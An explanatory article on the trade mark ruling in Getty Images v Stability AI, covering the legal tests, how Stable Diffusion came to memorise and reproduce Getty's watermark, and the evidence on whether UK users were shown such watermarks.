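# The trade mark claim over watermarks in Getty Images v Stability AI

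## The dispute, the model versions and the law

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English lawsuit about an image generator that sometimes reproduced a photo agency's watermark on the pictures it made. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London held that Stability AI, the company behind the generator, had infringed registered trade marks of Getty Images, but only through watermarks produced by some early versions of the software. Getty won on no other claim, and the judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), describes the infringement findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope", where "historic" means that they concern the past.

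### Getty Images and its trade marks

Getty Images was founded in 1995 and grew through mergers into one of the world's leading sellers of picture licences. Newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and airlines pay it to use photographs, video and illustrations. Some are news pictures, and the rest are stock images, made in advance for general use. Getty also owns iStock, a stock-image website it acquired in 2006.

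Anyone can search Getty's websites for free, but every picture on them has a watermark, a translucent grey banner across the image with the name Getty Images or iStock. On still photographs, the photographer's name appears underneath. Downloaded copies keep the watermark unless the customer buys a licence. The watermark therefore makes the pictures unsuitable for unpaid use and shows whom to pay for a licence.

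GETTY IMAGES and ISTOCK are registered trade marks. A registration protects a name or logo for the goods and services its owner has listed. Getty relied on five registrations (the Marks). Getty Images (US) Inc owns the three for GETTY IMAGES, and iStockphoto LP, a Canadian partnership in the same group, owns the two for ISTOCK.

| Mark | UK registration | Date | Classes of goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|
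| GETTY IMAGES (words) | UK00902313005 | 24 July 2001 | 9, 16, 35, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 |
| GETTY IMAGES (figurative) | UK00908257925 | 29 April 2009 | 9, 16, 35, 38, 39, 41, 42, 45 |
| GETTY IMAGES (words) | UK00911410859 | 10 December 2012 | 9, 42, 45 |
| ISTOCK (words) | UK00906776819 | 25 March 2008 | 9, 35, 38, 42, 45 |
| ISTOCK (words) | UK00908257297 | 29 April 2009 | 16, 40, 41 |

The class numbers come from an international scheme for sorting goods and services. Getty's class 16 entries include photographs, and the class 41 entry for the figurative Mark includes "digital imaging services". All five registrations are about a decade older than Stable Diffusion, and the parties argued over whether the registered wording fitted the product. Stability accepted that the Marks were distinctive and had a reputation. Getty had used its own name and logo almost unchanged for 30 years, and the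 iStock name since at least 2003.

The Sign is what the defendant is accused of using. Here it was the generated watermark, the model's imitation of Getty's banner. The judge wrote it as "watermark*".

### Stable Diffusion and the ways of reaching it

The defendant, Stability AI Limited, is an English company founded in November 2019. Its image generator, Stable Diffusion, turns a text prompt into a picture. It starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result fits the prompt. The model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine what it produces. Every version was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses and captions compiled by a German non-profit organisation. Stability accepted that some training images came from Getty's websites, and for the purposes of the case it admitted that one large part of the list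 contained links to about 12.3 million Getty items. Pictures on those sites carry a watermark, which the model learned to imitate.

Users could access the model in three ways. The most demanding was to download the weights from Hugging Face and the code from GitHub, two sites where developers share their work, and run the model on their own computers. Programmers could instead connect other software to the Developer Platform, a paid service that generated pictures from prompts on Stability's computing system outside the UK. DreamStudio, a website that Stability also hosted abroad, required no technical skill. Its users opened an account, bought credits, typed a prompt and pressed a button marked "Dream". The site then showed them four pictures by default.

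| Version | Release | Download | Developer Platform | DreamStudio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to 1.4 (v1.x) | About 22 August 2022 | Yes, from pages of the research group CompVis | Yes, for a limited time | v1.4 only |
| v2.0 | 24 November 2022 | Yes, from Stability's pages | From 25 November 2022, since discontinued | About 1 December 2022 to early 2024 |
| v2.1 | December 2022 | Yes, from Stability's pages | Yes, since discontinued | No dates in the judgment |
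| SD XL | Beta on 13 April 2023; later releases in June, July and November 2023 | Yes, except the beta | Yes | Yes |
| v1.6 | About November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |

The Developer Platform took that name in July 2023. It replaced an earlier service, the API Platform, and the judge uses the newer name for both in the findings on v1.x. The table omits version 1.5, an unofficial release from about October 2022, because Getty dropped it from its case.

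Stability trained v2.0 from scratch on a new dataset, with none of the old weights, and the filters on the training data also changed over time. A watermark from one version therefore did not prove that another version would produce one. Both sides agreed that Getty had to show, for each version and brand, that the model had generated at least one watermark in the UK. At trial, Stability raised the threshold question of whether any real user in the UK had ever been shown one.

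For v1.x, the judge also had to decide who had released the model. The research behind Stable Diffusion came from CompVis, a computer vision group at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, and Stability had provided the computing power to train the model. Getty argued that Stability had nevertheless launched v1.x as its own product. It cited emails from the summer of 2022 in which Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, wrote of "our stable diffusion image model", and links on Stability's website that led users to the files.

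The judge read the emails as those of collaborators. The files were on CompVis's pages. Their licence named two researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, "and contributors" as the copyright owners, and Rombach did not yet work for Stability. When v2.0 came out three months later, it was on Stability's own pages and the licence named Stability. In her view, a link only showed people where to find the model. Funding and helping with the development did not make Stability directly liable either. Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, so it had no other way to include these downloads in its claim.

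So for v1.x only the Developer Platform and DreamStudio counted. That still left a large number of users within the claim. A TechCrunch article from October 2022, which the judge cited, reported more than 1.5 million DreamStudio users, compared with more than 200,000 downloads of the model.

### The legal tests

Getty relied on three kinds of infringement under section 10 of the *Trade Marks Act 1994* and on passing off, an older rule developed by judges. All three kinds require someone other than the owner to use a sign in the UK, in the course of trade, without the owner's consent and in relation to goods or services. Use includes putting the sign on goods or offering a service under it. Stability admitted that its model could produce Getty watermarks, but argued that users were responsible for them, that they were not a commercial message from Stability, and that they appeared only when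 a user deliberately tried to get them.

Courts answer many of the further questions from the perspective of the average consumer. This is an imaginary buyer or user who is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful, and who can seldom compare the Mark and the Sign side by side.

**Section 10(1)** covers the use of an identical sign for identical goods or services, known as double identity. An example is a market trader selling shirts under a shirtmaker's exact registered name. The owner need not prove confusion, because the law presumes it unless the defendant shows otherwise, which Stability did not try to do. But the test of identity is strict. The sign must reproduce the Mark without any change, or with differences so slight that the average consumer may not notice them. This test is hard to meet for watermarks generated by a model that often garbles lettering.

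**Section 10(2)** applies where the sign, or the goods or services, are similar rather than identical. The owner must then show a likelihood of confusion. For example, an unrelated coffee bar called Blue Byrd would infringe a café chain's registered mark Bluebird if a significant proportion of customers would think it was a branch of the chain or licensed by it. It is not enough that the second name reminds them of the first. Mistaken belief in a licence was important in Getty's case because a user might know that a computer had made the picture and still think that Getty had granted a licence.

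**Section 10(3)** protects Marks with a reputation and does not require confusion. If a firm sold drain cleaner under a famous chocolate maker's name, few shoppers would think the chocolate maker had made it, but the name might lose some of its appeal, which lawyers call tarnishment. The subsection also covers dilution, in which a Mark loses its power to call one business to mind, and free-riding, in which the user of the sign takes unfair advantage of the Mark's reputation. To prove dilution or free-riding, the owner must show a change in consumers' economic behaviour or a serious likelihood of one, which a court may infer from the circumstances but may not guess. Stability argued that tarnishment requires the same proof.

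Passing off needs no registration. Lord Oliver said in the Jif lemon case of 1990 that "no man may pass off his goods as those of another", a passage reproduced in NIPC Branding's *Auntie Jane's Trade Mark Tips No 10* (2022). In that case, the House of Lords upheld an order against a company that wanted to sell lemon juice in a plastic lemon much like the one shoppers knew as Jif. The claimant has to prove a misrepresentation to customers that damages its goodwill, roughly the custom that a good name attracts. The action protects this goodwill, not the name or logo itself. HMRC, the British tax authority, draws the same distinction in *CG68210*.

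Getty said its passing-off claim would succeed or fail with the trade mark claim. The judge could not see that it added anything to the infringements she had found. She also doubted whether passing off covers confusion that arises only after a customer has acquired the product, as when someone who has already signed up sees a watermark. Neither side wanted to argue the point further, and she left the claim undecided.

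### From the claim to the judgment

Getty issued its claim on 16 January 2023, a few days after a group of American artists had sued Stability and two other companies in the United States, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Art Faces Suits as Photo Owners Fight Online Free-for-All* (2023) recounts. SD XL and v1.6 did not yet exist. In July 2023 Stability asked the court to dispose of the claims about training and about importing the model without a trial, and the judge refused. That November Getty confirmed that it would not rely on pictures from prompts that contained its own trade marks, such as a request for a Getty Images watermark. In April 2024 the court ordered a first trial on liability alone. The trial opened on 9 June 2025 with a list of 57 issues, but far fewer remained when it ended on 30 June.

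The issues Getty dropped were mostly about copyright, which had been the larger part of the case. Getty had alleged that Stability copied millions of its photographs to train the model, but later accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK. It had also alleged that some generated pictures infringed copyright in its photographs. By the time Getty dropped that claim, Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that point. The claim under the database right, which protects investment in organised collections of data, depended on the other two and was dropped with them.

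Getty abandoned all three claims shortly before closing submissions. In a letter of 20 June, it attributed the decision to the effect of the oral evidence. The judge formally dismissed the claims in December 2025. Her ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), required the order to record that Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest that the court had decided them. An English ruling on whether training an image model infringes copyright will have to come from another case.

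One copyright claim, for secondary infringement, did reach judgment. It is unlawful to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of a work if one knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model weights were such an article. The judge accepted that an article need not be a physical object, but held that a model which has never stored or reproduced the photographs is not a copy of them. Getty's appeal on this point came before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

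The trade mark claim avoided these difficulties because it concerned what people in Britain saw on their screens. It did not depend on where Stability had trained the model or whether the weights contained a copy of any photograph. Getty had to show that a user in the UK had generated a picture bearing a recognisable imitation of its banner, using a version of the model for whose release Stability was responsible.

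## How Stable Diffusion came to draw Getty's watermark

Stable Diffusion learned to draw Getty's banner in training, along with every other common feature of photographs, and the two sides' technical experts agreed on how this happened. Getty called Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images. Stability called Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, who created the U-Net, the type of network at the core of Stable Diffusion. The High Court took much of its account of the technology from a primer the two professors wrote together.

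### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model is essentially a program for removing noise from pictures. During training, the software spoils a picture with random noise and the model tries to predict the noise. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the spoiled picture as

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and t is the step number. The value of aₜ falls from 1 at step 0, where the picture is intact, to 0 at the last step, where only noise remains. The software measures how far the model's prediction is from the true ε and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model also receives each picture's caption, so it learns which words go with which shapes.

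Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that it works on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. This saves so much memory that the first version could run on a home computer with a good graphics card. A user's prompt becomes a picture in four steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The software fills a compressed image with random noise.
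3. The U-Net predicts the noise, guided by the prompt, and the software removes some of it. This step repeats many times.
4. Another network, the autoencoder, converts the result into pixels.

Stable Diffusion normally starts from different noise each time, so the same prompt produces many different pictures. A watermark may be legible in one, a grey smear in another and absent from a third.

The model does not use the training pictures in these four steps, and its weights are too small to hold them all. The pictures listed in LAION-5B take up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of v1.1 to 1.4 fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. Training therefore favours patterns that many pictures share.

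### Why the banner became a feature of its own

The software adjusts the weights after each small batch of pictures, using the combined corrections from the whole batch. One picture has little influence because the others may require different changes. But when many pictures contain the same pattern, their corrections for it are similar, and the weights shift consistently towards predicting it. Getty's banner was such a pattern, because pictures as different as a footballer, a president and a temple garden all have the same translucent strip and lettering on Getty's site. A model that predicts the strip makes smaller errors on all of them.

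Engineers call it memorisation when a model reproduces something from its training data. They usually want a model to generalise, or apply what it has learned to new prompts, but a large network can do both. It uses most of its weights for general patterns and some for particular things that appeared very often in its training data. Farid and Brox thought the main cause of memorisation was repetition, either because the dataset contains many copies of a picture or because the training runs through the same data too many times.

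The experts distinguished a memorised watermark from a memorised picture. If the model had been trained repeatedly on a single watermarked photograph, it would have memorised the whole photograph. To put the watermark on new pictures, it probably needed training on varied watermarked pictures with varied captions. The experts thought that prompts for the watermark might be harder to find than prompts for a memorised picture, because a user can try typing the picture's caption, but a watermark has no caption of its own. They agreed that some prompts nevertheless produce the watermark often and others hardly ever. Neither could calculate how likely it was to appear in general, since that would take a huge number of test pictures from a very wide range of prompts.

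The experts turned to a study by Nasr and colleagues for the number of repetitions needed. The judgment calls it the Carlini study, after another of its authors. Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, used their captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each. Among the resulting 175 million pictures, they identified 109 near-copies of training pictures. Farid and Brox took the study to show memorisation at between 200 and 3,000 duplicates. Nasr and colleagues write that their method succeeded most often with pictures duplicated at least 100 times, but warn that they searched only among heavily duplicated pictures. The experts would not say whether a watermark needs the same number of repetitions.

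A rough comparison suggests that the banner was far above any such threshold. In that study, a picture with 100 copies made up about one in a million of the training examples. Stability admitted that the English part of LAION-5B contained 12.3 million Getty items. That is about one in 190 of its 2.32 billion entries, a share several thousand times larger than the copied picture's. Some may have dropped out before training, and the judge declined to find how many remained.

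Later experiments support the emphasis on repetition. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a small model trained on a standard collection of tiny pictures, 64 of which were repeated between 2 and 800 times. Of the 50,000 pictures the model generated, 16,605 were copies of one of those 64. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) supports the experts' other point, that a model can memorise the duplicated part of its data and still generalise from the rest. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that the longer a model trains, the more its predictions lean towards its training pictures, whether or not it ever reproduces one.

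Researchers now distinguish global memorisation, of a whole picture, from local memorisation, of part of one. A watermark on an otherwise new picture fits the local kind. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that local memorisation is harder to detect and reduce. The usual remedy for memorisation is to delete duplicates from the training data, and a survey of the field, *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), reports that this works, but it is poorly suited to watermarks. A program that looks for duplicates will keep a watermarked photograph of a footballer and another of a temple garden, because they are different pictures. The watermark then stays in the data with both, so developers have to look for the watermark itself.

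### The watermark filter and what it missed

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built the LAION-5B dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected the addresses of pictures that had "alt text", the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the image. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture, to discard poor matches, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Every picture on Getty's websites has its own address and a caption in the alt text, so this process could gather millions of them without anyone choosing Getty as a source.

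The LAION team also ran a watermark detector, which gave each picture a score between 0 and 1. They published the scores with the dataset and left users to decide which pictures to exclude. They recommended the dataset for academic research only, and advised against using it in working products without carefully studying how the resulting models behaved.

The judge saw no evidence that anyone filtered out watermarked pictures when v1.1 was first trained. Filtering began with v1.2. According to its model card, a short document describing the model, the training data included only pictures with an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. Brox could not tell whether this limit was strict or how many watermarked pictures had got through. He still expected the model to produce some watermarks, and remarked that people who can build such complicated models "still cannot build filters that are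 100% correct".

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) later tested LAION's watermark scores on 1,308 random pictures from LAION-5B that had been checked by eye. Of these, 176 (13.45%) had watermarks. At the same limit of 0.5, the scores flagged only 51.13% of the watermarked pictures, and only 34.09% of the pictures they flagged had a watermark. A filter at that limit would have removed 90 watermarked pictures and 174 clean ones but left 86 watermarked ones, reducing the watermarked share from about 13% to about 8%.

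These figures cover watermarks of every kind, and the detector may have done better on a banner as large as Getty's. Detectors generally share this weakness, though. Another one, which Lee and colleagues tested, found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test set but only 52% of those in a sample of ordinary web pictures. Many web pictures contain writing, such as signs or slogans, which detectors often mistake for a watermark.

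### What Stability's staff saw

Stability knew about the problem before the first public release. On 28 July 2022 Bill Cusick, who wrote and tested prompts for the company, told colleagues in a chat that watermarks were still appearing in architectural renderings, "maybe once every 20-25 instances", and that they looked like Getty's or something similar. The model came out less than four weeks later. On 15 September Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, received an email notification from Hugging Face about v1.4. Its writer warned that any prompt containing "vector art", a style of flat digital illustration, would very often produce a repeated iStock watermark, and thought that someone had probably scraped iStock's artwork without permission.

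In February 2023, a DreamStudio user reported that a Getty watermark had appeared again. The support team replied that the training data probably included watermarked pictures and that certain words made a watermark more likely. The team called this "an unfortunate byproduct" of such a large dataset. DreamStudio was then running v1.x and v2.0.

On 4 February 2023, while Stability was developing SD XL, Tim Dockhorn wrote in an internal chat that the model still generated clearly visible watermarks, as expected, because they were "in half of the data". The judge inferred that about half of the pictures in the training set for the next version had watermarks. That is far more than the 13% that Lee and colleagues found in LAION-5B as a whole, but Dockhorn's figure may have been only an estimate.

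A month later one of the development models put a Getty watermark on a picture of a steampunk musician. Discussing it on 4 March, staff questioned whether it was wise to launch a new model that did this. One of them thought the picture was a fluke, because the team had already removed Getty's pictures from the data. He or she suspected that the watermark came from copies posted on Pinterest. If so, excluding Getty's own websites was not enough. A colleague was training a better watermark detector, and the team was "dewatermarking" the dataset. One participant advised going back to an earlier state of the model and resuming training on the cleaned data.

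The work had not yet succeeded everywhere on 10 March. Joe Penna reported that the "alpha" model produced a watermark in every other picture, while the "beta" had produced none so far. Another colleague had just received four pictures, all watermarked. Conner Ruhl, a software engineer, kept getting watermarks and unwanted furniture, and predicted that users would complain about the watermarks at once. The furniture seemed to be a side effect of what the team called the "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a filter or an added function. Stability released SD XL Beta on 13 April.

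These messages are good evidence that Stability knew of the problem and worked on it, but weaker evidence of how often watermarks appeared, because the rates are staff members' impressions from whatever prompts they were trying. The judge found the chats hard to follow in places. Stephan Auerhahn, a former Stability engineer who had taken part in them, accepted in court that watermarks had been "too prevalent" with SD XL. The judge understood him to mean the months before release, since Getty's counsel had shown him only messages from that period.

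### Why the versions behaved differently

The v1.x versions are successive stages of one training run. The developers of v1.2 resumed training from the existing model, which had already learned from data with no known watermark filter. Filtering the data at that point reduced the model's further exposure to the banner but did not erase what it had already learned. The advice in March 2023 to return to an earlier state of SD XL fits this explanation.

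Stability trained v2.0 from scratch on new data and with a new text encoder. A different encoder represents the same words by different numbers, which may be one reason why "vector art" produced iStock watermarks in Getty's tests of v1.2 to 1.4 but not in its tests of v2.x. The experts thought it likely that Stability had also filtered the new data for watermarks. Getty's watermarks still appeared in the output, so enough of them must have remained in the data for the model to learn the pattern.

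SD XL benefited from the removal work in early 2023, and v1.6 used the same architecture. Brox supposed that few watermarked pictures remained in their training data, either because the filter was better or because Stability had found another way to remove those from Getty. He could not confirm this because the SD XL model cards no longer described the training. Neither side measured how the number of watermarked pictures in the training data affected the number of generated watermarks. The court therefore had to judge each version mainly by the pictures people had obtained from it.

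## Whether anyone in Britain was shown a watermark

No member of the British public gave evidence of having seen Stable Diffusion put a Getty watermark on a picture. Getty relied on watermarked pictures from users in other countries or unknown places, and on others that its own lawyers had generated for the trial. The High Court had to use these to decide, for each version of the model, whether an ordinary user in the UK had probably been shown a Getty watermark.

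### What Getty had to prove

In an English civil case, the claimant must prove its facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning they are more likely true than not. For each version of Stable Diffusion, Getty had to prove that at least one real user in the UK had been shown a picture with a Getty Images watermark, and at least one had been shown a picture with an iStock watermark. One picture was enough in each case because Stability did not plead that any infringement was too trivial to matter, a defence known as *de minimis*. Its counsel, Hugo Cuddigan KC, confirmed that it would not.

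Stability's written defence neither admitted nor denied that users had generated watermarks. This is called a non-admission, and it requires the claimant to prove the point without committing the defendant to a different account. Getty argued that it needed little evidence against such a defence and did not have to show how probable a watermark was. The judge did not require Getty to show a specific probability, but she held that the burden of proof stays with the claimant whether the defendant denies a fact or declines to admit it.

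Stability's concessions at trial helped Getty's case on the early versions. In its opening submissions, Stability accepted that watermarks from v1.x were "non-trivial" in number and had appeared "sporadically" even with prompts Getty had not designed. Cuddigan later explained that this referred to the whole world, not to Britain. For v2.1, Stability accepted that users could get a watermark without trying to, but called the number insignificant. It made no such concession for SD XL or v1.6.

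### Pictures found online

Getty had collected pictures that members of the public had generated and posted online or sent to the company. They included 26 with Getty Images watermarks and others with iStock watermarks. Most were hard to use as evidence because nobody knew which version of Stable Diffusion had made them. Getty could name the version for only six, five from v2.1 and one from SD XL. The full prompt was known for only eight.

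The judge disregarded the SD XL picture, the steampunk musician from Stability's internal chat of March 2023, because the public never used the model that made it. Getty conceded that the watermark on one of the v2.1 pictures was too blurred to infringe. Of the remaining four pictures, one showed a musician, one showed two girls hugging, and two showed a Japanese temple garden.

These four helped Getty because the known prompts were ordinary. One user had typed "photo of two girls hugging", another "japanese temple garden with blooming sakura and kami". Brox, Stability's expert, accepted that these prompts had none of the features he thought made a watermark more likely. The person who posted the temple gardens on Hugging Face, on 27 December 2022, wrote that half of the pictures from that prompt carried something like Getty's grey stamp, and that adding a negative prompt, which tells the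 model what to leave out, had not removed it completely. When the picture of the musician was posted on the discussion site Reddit, other users replied that they had seen the same thing with v2.x, and one added that v1.x did it too.

The judge inferred that two more groups of pictures came from v1.x, because both dated from before version 1.5 came out. On 27 August 2022, five days after the public release, a Reddit user posted four pictures of a factory with equipment to capture its carbon emissions. The prompt asked for "vector art", and one of the pictures had a clear iStock watermark. On 1 October, a user in the United States sent Getty a batch of pictures with iStock watermarks, asked whether they were legal to use, and said that one prompt produced the watermark well over half the time.

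The judge did not infer which model had made a picture when its date left several possibilities. One picture, of a group of women, was sent to Getty on 28 August 2022 and had a Getty Images watermark. The sender complained about Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney together, so any of the three could have made it. Other pictures might have come from version 1.5, which was not part of the case. Two more came from websites with no apparent connection to Stability. In a Reddit discussion of one of these, a user who had made a "ridiculous amount" of pictures reported never having seen anything close to it, but this user did not use the standard models.

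Getty blacked out the names of the people who had written to it and called none of them as witnesses, so nobody could ask them which version of Stable Diffusion they had used or how they had accessed it. The judge said this limited the usefulness of their messages, though the messages did show that real users had generated watermarks.

None of these users was known to be in Britain. Getty's counsel, Lindsay Lane KC, argued that a watermark generated anywhere was equally good evidence that watermarks had been generated in the UK, and the judge agreed. Neither expert had distinguished between countries, and Stability gave no good reason to do so. Finnegan's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2026), a commentary by an American law firm, describes this as treating pictures of unproven origin as evidence of likely generation in the UK. The inference is sound for the model, because its weights are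 the same wherever the user is. It also assumes that British users type similar prompts to other English speakers, which nobody disputed.

### Getty's experiments

Farid, Getty's expert, worked with the company's solicitors, Fieldfisher, to find out whether each version could produce a watermark at all. Emma Varty, a solicitor at the firm, chose or wrote most of the prompts. They used four kinds:

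- **Verbatim prompts** were captions copied from Getty's websites. Varty picked them at random from the complaint in Getty's American lawsuit. One describes Barack Obama at a White House welcoming ceremony for the French president, with the date, the place and the programme of the visit.
- **Reworded prompts** were captions that Farid had asked ChatGPT to rephrase.
- **Inspired prompts** were Varty's own sentences in the style of a caption, such as one about the singer Dua Lipa performing at Wembley Stadium on a particular date.
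- **Invented prompts** were short and used the words "news photo" or "vector art", which Varty thought might produce a watermark. Examples are "Obama, news photo" and "Vector art spaceship".

The table counts the watermarked pictures that Getty relied on from these experiments.

| Version | Verbatim | Reworded | Inspired or invented | Of these, "news photo" | Of these, "vector art" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
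| v1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| v1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| v1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| v2.0 | 8 | None listed | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| v2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 95 pictures in total, the three from "vector art" prompts had iStock watermarks and the rest had Getty Images watermarks. The judge did not record how many attempts it took to produce them, so a success rate can't be calculated from them.

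SD XL and v1.6 produced no watermarks in these experiments, despite about 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to elicit them. Separate tests, which Getty had run for the copyright claim it later abandoned, produced four watermarked pictures. SD XL put a distorted Getty Images watermark on a picture of the actor Donald Glover, and v1.6 produced three watermarked pictures of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. Two of the four prompts were verbatim captions and one was a reworded caption. The fourth ended with "Getty Images stock photo", and Getty had promised not to rely on prompts that contained its own trade marks.

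Brox called the experiments a "proof of existence", and Farid agreed that they showed some prompts could produce a watermark but not how often a user would see one. Both experts thought Getty's prompts probably made watermarks look more common than they were, since the model had been trained on Getty's pictures and captions.

Both sides accepted that the 95 pictures would help Getty only if their prompts resembled what real users typed. Varty's evidence made that harder to show. Most users want a picture that looks good, but she said she had been interested only in getting watermarks and would have carried on with a prompt that produced ugly or absurd pictures as long as they had watermarks.

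### Do users copy captions?

Getty suggested that someone who wanted a picture like one on its website, but did not want to pay for it, might paste the caption into Stable Diffusion. Farid supported this, saying that using captions as prompts was not an anomalous way to use an image generator. His example was a picture of the Indian industrialist Ratan Tata from a public channel where users of Midjourney, a competing generator, share their work. In cross-examination he accepted that the prompt for that picture was not a verbatim caption, and that he did not think he had found any verbatim captions in the channel.

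Getty had better evidence from its own image generator, which it launched in 2023. Andrea Gagliano, who heads Getty's work on artificial intelligence, arranged a comparison of 470,000 prompts from the generator's users with Getty's captions. In 690 of the prompts, or only 0.15%, at least five words matched a caption. This showed that some people do use captions as prompts.

Stability answered with 10,000 randomly selected prompts that its own users had typed into SD XL 1.0 or v1.6, through DreamStudio or the Developer Platform, on three days in March and April 2025. Getty had agreed to the method and chosen the days. Stability's counsel scaled Gagliano's figures to 10,000 prompts, and Gagliano accepted the comparison.

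| Length of the match with a caption | Getty's generator, per 10,000 prompts | Stable Diffusion, in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words or more | 15 | 1 |
| 10 words or more | 8 | 0 |
| 15 words or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20 words or more | 3 | 0 |

The only match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone could have written without seeing Getty's website. The true difference was probably larger than the table suggests. Gagliano's 470,000 prompts were in many languages, but all 690 matches were in English, so the match rate among English prompts must have been higher. She agreed that the figures showed her original point was "demonstrably wrong" for Stable Diffusion.

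Getty later objected that 10,000 prompts were too few. The judge rejected this because Fieldfisher had itself proposed a sample of that size, in five sets of 2,000. The sample was large enough for the comparison. If Stable Diffusion's users copied captions as often as Getty's customers did, a sample that size would have one match or none less than once in 100,000 tries. A better objection is that the prompts came from people using later versions in 2025, and people who tried v1.4 in the summer of 2022 may have behaved differently.

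The judge disregarded the verbatim prompts because there was no example of a Stable Diffusion user pasting in a caption and getting a watermark. She also disregarded the reworded prompts, because a user would have to find a caption and then take the trouble to rephrase it. Getty argued that people might write similar prompts simply by describing the scene they wanted. She found no evidence for this, but Brox's evidence gives the argument some support. He did not expect rewording to affect the chance of a watermark, since the ideas in a prompt matter more than its exact words. If so, a user who has never seen a caption but describes the same red-carpet scene might get the same result.

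The inspired prompts failed because they were too much like Getty's captions. They followed its house style for news, sport and entertainment, giving the person, event, place and then the date in an order unusual in Britain. The judge thought only someone who knew the captions would write like that. Most of the inspired prompts also asked for a fake picture of a real person at an event that never happened. She had seen no evidence that such a request had produced a watermark for any real user.

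### "News photo" and "vector art"

The remaining 17 of the 95 pictures came from invented prompts. These prompts were short, and their key phrases had a purpose other than producing a watermark.

There was direct evidence that real users put "vector art" in their prompts. The phrase was in the prompt for the carbon-capture factory, which the judge had already linked to v1.x, and in another real user's prompt from January 2023. Hugging Face had warned Stability's chief executive about the same phrase in September 2022. In Varty's tests, it produced an iStock watermark with v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4, but not with v2.x. The judge concluded that at least one real user in the UK had probably had the same result with each of those three versions.

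For "news photo" she had only one example from real life, and it came from version 1.5. Someone had used the prompt "Old donald trump behind bars in a jail, news photo" and received pictures with a Getty Images watermark. To get from there to a British user of the versions in the case, the judge reasoned in several steps:

1. The Trump pictures showed that a real person had used the phrase with an image generator.
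2. Farid had explained that Midjourney users often add stock phrases to every prompt, such as the name of a camera lens, to make their pictures look more realistic. "News photo" could serve the same purpose.
3. It was therefore reasonable to infer that people in the UK had used it with the versions in the case.
4. Varty's tests had produced Getty Images watermarks with the phrase in v1.2 to 1.4 and v2.x. Brox accepted that it probably raised the chance of one, because Getty's websites contain many news photos.
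5. At least one UK user had therefore probably received one.

Stability objected that the model cards warned against using the model for true representations of people or events. The judge did not think this would stop people from "playing around" with it. The fourth step is the weakest because Getty had not measured how often the phrase produced a watermark. If it did so very rarely, a few British users might have typed it without seeing one. The finding therefore depends on there being many users, and there is good evidence that v1.4 had them.

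By October 2022, DreamStudio's users had created more than 170 million pictures, according to Stability's chief executive. Of the versions in the case, only v1.4 was then available on the site. If 1% of those pictures came from Britain and one in 100,000 had a watermark, there would have been 17 British pictures with a watermark. Both rates are assumptions, chosen to be low. Stability cited an article in Everypixel Journal estimating that Stability's official channels accounted for 690 million of 12.59 billion Stable Diffusion pictures, or less than 5.5%. The judge replied that even a small fraction of such a total was likely to be a very considerable number.

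The finding is less secure for v1.2 and v1.3. Only use through the Developer Platform counted for these versions, and the judge cited no separate figures for how many people had used them there. She relied on the evidence for v1.x in general and on Stability's concession, which covered all v1.x versions.

Stability asked for permission to appeal, arguing that the evidence could not support the findings about activity in the UK. The judge refused permission in her ruling of 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She said that she had reviewed the evidence in detail and that her findings were "neither wrong nor rationally insupportable".

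### Stability's tests and the limits of an empty sample

Stability also generated its own pictures to show that ordinary prompts did not produce watermarks. It took 1,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a public archive of pictures that users had made with v1.x on the chat service Discord. Stability had hosted the Discord server, according to the acknowledgements in *DiffusionDB* (2022), the paper that introduced the archive. The part of the archive Stability drew from holds 2 million pictures and 1.5 million different prompts, according to *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024), a study of the archive's prompts. Stability ran the 1,000 prompts on v1.4, v2.1, SD XL 1.0 and v1.6, with 4,000 requests to each version, and none of the pictures had a watermark.

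In another test, Stability used 525 of the caption prompts that Gagliano had found among those entered by users of Getty's generator. It made about 2,100 pictures with each of the same four versions. Again there were no watermarks, except perhaps on one picture, where Farid pointed out two very distorted ones in a corner. Getty had produced watermarks with captions, but this may be because it used a different kind. Varty had used long news captions, whereas about half of the matches in Gagliano's data were shorter than ten words.

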